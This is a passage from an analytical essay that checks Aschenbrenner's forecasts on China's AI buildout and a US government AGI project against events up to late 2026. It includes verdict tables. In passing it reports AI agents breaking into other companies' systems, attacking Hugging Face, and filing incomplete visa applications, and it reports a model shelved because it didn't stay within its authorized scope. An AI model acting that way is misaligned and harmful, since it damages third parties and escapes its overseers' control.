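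He thought China could afford this, because making a chip accounts for a small part of what a data center costs. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, is less than 20% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and the chips are 50% to 60% of the cost of the data center. If manufacturing cost three times as much and the seller's profit per chip stayed the same, then

extra cost = 2 × 20% × (50% to 60%) = 20% to 24%

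A government that wanted a cluster badly enough would hardly give up over that.

The calculation matters only if China can make enough chips, which he called "a critical open question". In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler has a reason to say the controls work, and Huawei's output has probably grown since. But even if each chip matched an H100, Huawei would have to make more than five times that many in a year to fill Colossus 2.

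Memory is a second obstacle. Aschenbrenner was puzzled that Chinese chipmakers could still import high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024.

Aschenbrenner was right about China's electricity buildout. He wrote that in a decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. China added about 430 GW in 2024 alone, according to its government's figures, or roughly a third of total US capacity. About four-fifths of that was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but the total is still far more than the United States adds in a year.

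Aschenbrenner concluded that power, not chips, would limit the largest clusters, and that China could therefore "simply outbuild the US". But chips seem to be the tighter limit for China. It has plenty of electricity but too few advanced chips, so its advantage in construction hasn't yet produced the biggest clusters. He could still be right by 2030 if Chinese factories can make enough advanced chips before the US solves its power problem.

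US policy has made it easier for China to buy foreign chips. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. These changes went against the advice of Aschenbrenner, who had called the original controls "incredibly prescient" and wanted the government to go further.

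The change has had little effect so far because the Chinese government has discouraged companies from buying the chips. Reports in July 2026 described H200 shipments as minimal. Chinese developers therefore remain short of computing power, partly because of their own government's choice.

### Has Beijing woken up?

Beijing has turned down H200s, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is two years away and will decide the next war. A government that believed this would take every chip it could get, even chips that were a generation old and taxed by Washington. Beijing appears to care more about building up Huawei and its suppliers, which would make sense if it expected AI to matter for decades or feared that Washington could cut off the supply of chips again.

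Spending is also evidence against a Chinese crash program. By one count, private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12 billion into AI in China. The highest available estimate of Chinese government funding that year is $56 billion. Together, the Chinese figures are less than a quarter of American private investment. Lower wages and construction costs mean that each dollar buys more in China, but probably not four times as much.

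CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about what Anthropic takes in every twelve hours at its October 2026 run rate. Z.ai raised money in January by listing in Hong Kong, and its market value rose from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and it looks like a fast-growing software company with enthusiastic investors.

China's open-weight releases are the strongest evidence against a secret national race. Aschenbrenner compared AGI secrets to the plans for a bomber or a nuclear submarine. China lets its leading companies publish their models for anyone to download, including the American military. A government that shared his view would presumably stop them. But open release also makes sense for companies that are behind, since it wins them users and outside help, and Beijing could end it as soon as a model seemed too valuable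 to share.

Chinese authorities also have other priorities, and have publicized court rulings that protect workers whose employers replaced them with AI. Such rulings make automation less profitable, which reduces what companies will pay for it. Aschenbrenner allowed that the Communist Party might decide AI threatened it and "impose stifling regulation", but he advised against counting on that.

There is still a case for calling it a race. Both governments describe AI as a strategic contest. America restricts exports and has sanctioned Chinese firms over stolen technology, while China is trying to replace foreign chips at great expense. A country that expects a long contest might well accept weaker models now in return for a supply of chips that nobody can cut off. China could also be running a secret program, as the US did with the Manhattan Project, which Congress didn't know about. But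 an AI program of similar ambition would need enormous data centers that satellites could photograph.

On the public evidence, Chinese AI looks more like ordinary industrial competition than a race to AGI. Companies compete for customers and investors, and the state protects domestic suppliers, much as it did with solar panels and electric cars. This could change quickly. Aschenbrenner's forecast applies "if and when" the Communist Party wakes up to AGI. He expected soaring AI revenue and the automation of software engineering to prompt this, and Chinese leaders can now see both.

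The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Aschenbrenner thought an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if a few months' lead could decide everything, either side would be tempted to cheat, and a secret program could overtake the other side before anyone noticed. He expected China to accept a deal only after America had clearly won. A dialogue commits neither side to anything, so it doesn't contradict him. He would be wrong if the two countries signed an agreement to limit training runs, with inspections, while they were still close in AI capability.

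### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratories pull far ahead unless their secrets leak | Not checkable, because nobody can confirm whether they leaked; the lead in public models is months | Proof that the secrets stayed safe, which would contradict the claim |
| Open models lag by a couple of years | Contradicted so far | A lag of 18 months or more over two generations |
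| China steals the key algorithms and matches US models | Not checkable on theft; China is close but still behind | An official account that traces a Chinese model to stolen methods |
| 7-nanometer chips are enough for the largest clusters | Pending; plausible on cost, far short on quantity | Huawei makes more than a million H100-equivalents in a year |
| China builds electricity supply faster than the United States | Vindicated | – |
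| China outbuilds the United States on the largest clusters | Pending; chips are the obstacle | A Chinese site takes the computing record |
| China launches a formidable AGI effort by 2027/28 | Pending; little public sign of one | A national program that pools chips and researchers, or an end to open releases |
| No safety treaty while the race is close | Pending; the two governments have agreed only to talk | A signed agreement with limits that each side can verify |

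## A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought the fear of losing to China would eventually make the US government take charge of AGI. As of early December 2026, the government has a task force, a voluntary agreement with six companies, and a Pentagon office with "Super Intelligence" in its name, but none of them directs the development of a frontier model.

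### The story he told

His account begins with frightening demonstrations, such as an AI system that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself. "Somewhere around 26/27 or so", the mood in Washington turns somber, and officials start to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers move to a secure location. All this is under way by "late 26/27/28".

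He also expects a coalition of democracies. Its core members would have a pact resembling the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime deal in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would bring their part of the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries, including some that aren't democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects.

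He is much less definite about the legal form. The Project "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", he writes, and the Pentagon's relationship with the laboratories might resemble the one it has "with Boeing or Lockheed Martin". It could be a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and the government, bound by defense contracts. He expects AI companies to return to civilian products once the danger has passed, just as Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* overlooks this passage when it calls his plan the largest peacetime nationalization in American history.

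Aschenbrenner writes that the government "will be at the helm" whatever form The Project takes. The Project requires officials to control what a laboratory builds, who works on it and who may use it. Most of what governments do about a new technology doesn't give them that control, including holding hearings, writing reports, requiring audits, stopping a dangerous model and buying AI.

### What Washington has done

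| Step | Legal force | Money | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | None | Attention |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Policy for federal agencies | None of its own | Attention |
| Pentagon contracts, July 2025 | Contracts | Up to $200 million for each of four companies | Procurement |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Executive order | Over $2.4 billion pledged by companies; about $100 million expected from the government | Research partnership |
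| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Voluntary promise | None | Self-regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Temporary task force | No public budget | Attention; may recommend oversight |
| Justice Department task force, announced November 2026 | Coordinates enforcement of existing law | No public budget | Oversight |

In November 2024, within six months of Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort, says the idea had circulated in Silicon Valley for years and became mainstream with the essays. But the commission can only advise Congress, which hasn't funded one.

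The following July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead told agencies to cut regulation, speed up permits for data centers and encourage open-weight models. Its support for open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggests that the government was not preparing to guard AGI like a nuclear secret.

The Genesis Mission sounds most like The Project. The executive order that created it, as quoted in Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission aims to speed up scientific discovery by connecting the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and data with AI models. The companies still develop the frontier models themselves.

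The mission's funding also doesn't fit Aschenbrenner's prediction, because it comes largely from companies. Mother Jones' *Trump calls on AI to speed up science* (2026) reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have committed over $2.4 billion to the mission, while the administration continues to cut federal research funding. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026) that officials were expected to add about $100 million of federal money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together invest $2.4 billion in a little over a day. A computing platform linked to the mission aims to pool 2 GW by 2030, a fiftieth of the power that Aschenbrenner predicted for a single cluster that year.

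### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are ordinary purchases, since the companies sell similar models to other customers and decide for themselves what to train next.

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep it out of defense work. The Pentagon was trying to exclude one of the best AI laboratories, whereas a government that regarded the laboratories as part of the national arsenal would want to keep it involved.

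The Pentagon had reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act instead, which is probably the quickest legal route to The Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains how this might work. The act lets the executive branch make companies accept contracts needed for national defense, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. By taking over the supply of computing power, the government could in effect ban frontier training runs outside its own project without nationalizing any company. The president therefore may not need a new law to take control, but he would need Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars.

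Trump has also talked about public ownership. In June he welcomed the idea of a "partnership" between the public and the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*. But a share of the profits wouldn't by itself give the government control of the companies. When it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it didn't get a seat on the board.

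Informal pressure may be stronger than any of these arrangements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back, and the board reversed its decision not to reinstate him. A president who can help restore the head of the world's leading AI chipmaker has a good deal of power over the industry, but Trump used it here to keep a private executive in charge of a private company.

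### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and stop it from hacking other systems.
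2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. A company can therefore choose who inspects it and, to a large extent, how. Trump called the promises "morally binding", which means nobody can sue over them.

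The accord resembles the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Aschenbrenner used those commitments as a model for how laboratories "might more-or-less 'voluntarily' agree to merge". Three years after the White House commitments, the companies have made another set but remain competitors. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, which gives thousands of new owners a claim on its profits.

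Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the task force has committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and that one of its first jobs is to study the risks. It first met on 15 October and has 120 days, so its recommendations should reach the president by mid-February 2027.

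Putting the head of US intelligence in charge fits Aschenbrenner's view that AI would become a national security matter. So does having Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But the force's job doesn't fit his view, since Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't work as an AI research laboratory.

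In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton compares the government to a police officer. He says his team told Anthropic to help the affected organizations repair their systems after its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website during tests. "If your product does that, you are responsible", he said. He treats the laboratory as a private business that is responsible for its product, whereas in The Project the government would be responsible.

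The force's most important result could be a legal duty to report breaches. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the force has already told laboratories to report incidents. It can recommend a requirement but can't pass a law, and Clayton leaves punishment to the FTC and the Justice Department. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department's own task force coordinates investigations and recommends priorities.

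A change in government terminology will make this forecast harder to grade in 2028. An executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, but its programs and contracts continue unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Government programs labeled "Super Intelligence" may therefore involve only ordinary AI software, such as tools for sorting documents.

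### A Congress that wants limits

Congress paid much more attention to AI in the second half of 2026, partly because AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* say an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill. House members from both parties have formed a caucus to investigate AI malfunctions.

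The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Aschenbrenner expected the government to put the economy "on wartime footing" to build chips, but voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers.

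The leading bills would let officials stop a laboratory's work but not tell it what to build. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and incident reports, and would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the ability to shut their systems down. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists to protect the public.

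There is also no sign of trillions of dollars in federal spending. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes a bill that House Republicans hope to pass before the new Congress meets. It would give the federal center for AI standards $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

Even the restraints will be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures could win that many votes, including a requirement that laboratories stop the theft of their models before training more powerful ones.

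Aschenbrenner thought a spy scandal was fairly likely to be a major trigger for a government project. He wrote that once Chinese infiltration of the laboratories became clear, every member of Congress would have "a strong opinion on the matter". The closest case so far is the Nvidia affair. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Huang. Members of Congress responded by demanding hearings and tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia isn't an AI laboratory in Aschenbrenner's sense, so the case doesn't refute him. But it suggests that when Congress is angry about espionage, it turns first to measures it already has.

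### The laboratories ask to slow down

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, commercial competition pushes the labs to race, and the government steps in late to impose order. In 2026 the companies began to slow down on their own. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope.

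Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then asked the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing external evaluators in each laboratory, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

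Trump refused, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he blamed the concerns on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Aschenbrenner anticipated the problem that Amodei describes. He wrote that American labs might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety and would have to coordinate to do it, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. The pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2, so they don't disprove his argument.

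Aschenbrenner did not foresee who would object to a government project. He attributes the government's absence to a lack of awareness and assumes that officials who understood superintelligence would agree about what to do. Trump has heard the companies' warnings and ordered his whole administration to use the word "superintelligence", yet he reached the opposite conclusion about what to do. A defender could reply that a president who applies the word to any chatbot hasn't grasped the idea, so the government still lacks awareness. But this reply saves the forecast only by defining awareness as agreement with Aschenbrenner.

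### How much does the quiet prove?

Aschenbrenner predicted a sudden move toward The Project rather than steady progress. He compares it to March 2020, when within a few weeks the United States shut down over Covid and Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP, and to the development of the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 and achieved little. The full-scale effort began in December 1941.

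If the turn comes late and suddenly, an uneventful 2026 is weak evidence against it. Suppose someone gives The Project an even chance of starting between November 2026 and December 2028, with each of the 26 months equally likely. If it hasn't started by a given date, and r is the share of those months still to come, then

updated chance = r ÷ (1 + r)

The estimate falls only to 48% at the end of 2026, but would drop to 32% at the end of 2027 and 19% by the middle of 2028. The even chance is just an illustration, but the forecast becomes much easier to test during 2027 with any similar starting estimate.

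The uranium committee first met in October 1939, 26 months before the full effort to build an atomic bomb began. The Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026. If Aschenbrenner's analogy holds and the delay is the same, a full AGI project would begin in December 2028, the last month of his window, and any longer delay would make his prediction wrong.

Both examples are also cases in which the government acted. He doesn't count dangers that experts agreed on but governments handled slowly, such as climate change. The shocks of 1941 and 2020 were also impossible to ignore. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in the month the bomb project expanded, and by late March 2020 Covid was filling hospitals. AI has caused frightening incidents, but it has also made money for millions of investors and saved its users work, so politicians face far more mixed pressure.

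The Covid case fits his forecast of sudden spending better than his forecast of a single project. Washington paid several competing companies to develop vaccines and promised to buy the doses, but it didn't merge or relocate their research teams. An AI emergency could lead to a similar program, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive large federal contracts but each still runs its own research.

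Public opinion is another difference. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. A public this worried would probably support a halt before it supported a crash program to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects a credible report that China is about to build it first, which could change public opinion.

### A definition that could fail

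The phrase "some form of" is so broad that a supporter in 2028 could point to the Genesis Mission, a large Pentagon contract or a licensing law and say that the government got involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

A fairer test is whether the government is in charge, which is his main claim. By that test, the Project exists if, by 31 December 2028, federal officials have binding authority over what at least two of the leading American laboratories train and who may use the resulting models, and are using that authority to build more capable AI. A grader can separately score his predictions about the trillions in spending, the merger of the laboratories and the secure site.

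Under this test, a joint venture run through defense contracts would count if the government set its goals and controlled access to its models. This fits the comparison with Boeing, which designs fighter jets to the Pentagon's requirements and can't sell them to whomever it likes. A government shareholding without a say in research wouldn't count. Nor would a kill switch or a safety license, because neither lets the government decide what gets built. A contract to supply the Pentagon with models that a company had already built for general use wouldn't count either.

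Secrecy could keep outsiders from checking this prediction for a while. But Aschenbrenner recommends against repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials. If the government followed his advice, outsiders would know about the program within months.

### Should there be one project?

Much of Aschenbrenner's argument for The Project concerns who would command superintelligence. He argues that once AI systems do the work of a laboratory's staff, its chief executive will no longer need the cooperation of employees who might refuse an illegal order, and could plausibly overthrow the government. Companies' internal checks don't reassure him, because "special AI lab governance structures" had already "collapsed the first time they were tested". He is apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and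 took him back within days.

He also thinks regulation is too slow for an intelligence explosion. His example is a team that gets ambiguous safety results and wonders whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports come in that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. An inspector with a checklist couldn't settle that question, and a private company wouldn't have the intelligence reports. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds a security argument, claiming that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory. If so, private development already gives China much of the benefit.

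Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the best-known objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if the United States tried to build a weapon that could dominate China, China would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by attacking data centers, and that a huge secure site would be easy to find by satellite. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's projects.

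Aschenbrenner accepts that other countries might attack American data centers, and wants the threat of nuclear retaliation to protect them. The objection also applies to private companies. If China believed that OpenAI was months from superintelligence, it would have the same reason to sabotage OpenAI. A government project would mainly make it harder for the United States to deny that it intended to build superintelligence.

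Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) objects to centralization itself and, on balance, favors several projects. A single project would end the race between American companies, but it would also remove the rivals, customers and competing models that limit what any one developer can do. Whoever controlled it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else in the country. Forethought doubts that security would clearly improve, because one project would be easier to defend but would attract the most determined thieves.

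The main question is whether constitutional checks would work inside The Project. Aschenbrenner trusts them, and wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration". The events of 2026 make his position harder to accept on safety grounds. Private companies were free to stop training, but if The Project had existed in September, a president who called the warnings a hoax would have decided whether to pause OpenAI's training.

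That freedom doesn't solve the coordination problem, since any company can also decide not to stop. The government could impose a common pause through a much smaller intervention than The Project, such as using the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act. A pause would be a more proportionate response than a merger if the danger is a careless race. A merger makes more sense if the danger is that China steals or overtakes the leading model, so the case for it depends on the leaks and the Chinese effort, which public evidence can't yet establish.

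### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations of AI | Vindicated for autonomous hacking | – |
| A somber mood in Washington around 2026/27 | Vindicated in Congress, but not in the White House | The president treats AGI as a national emergency |
| Officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI | Pending; an advisory commission proposed one, but Congress is mostly debating limits | Hearings on a bill to create one |
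| The leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" | Pending; no sign of it | Two of them pool their research under a federal contract |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Pending; thousands of times too little so far | An appropriation of $100 billion or more |
| A coalition of democracies develops AGI together | Pending; no public agreement to pool research | A treaty or joint program that shares models and chips |
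| The core researchers move to a secure site | Pending; no public sign | A laboratory moves its frontier team to a government-guarded site |
| "Some form of" government AGI project by the end of 2028 | Pending; nothing so far gives the government control | Binding federal authority over what two leading laboratories train |
| The government takes over once AGI is clearly near | Not checkable until that condition holds | A laboratory automates its research and stays under private command |
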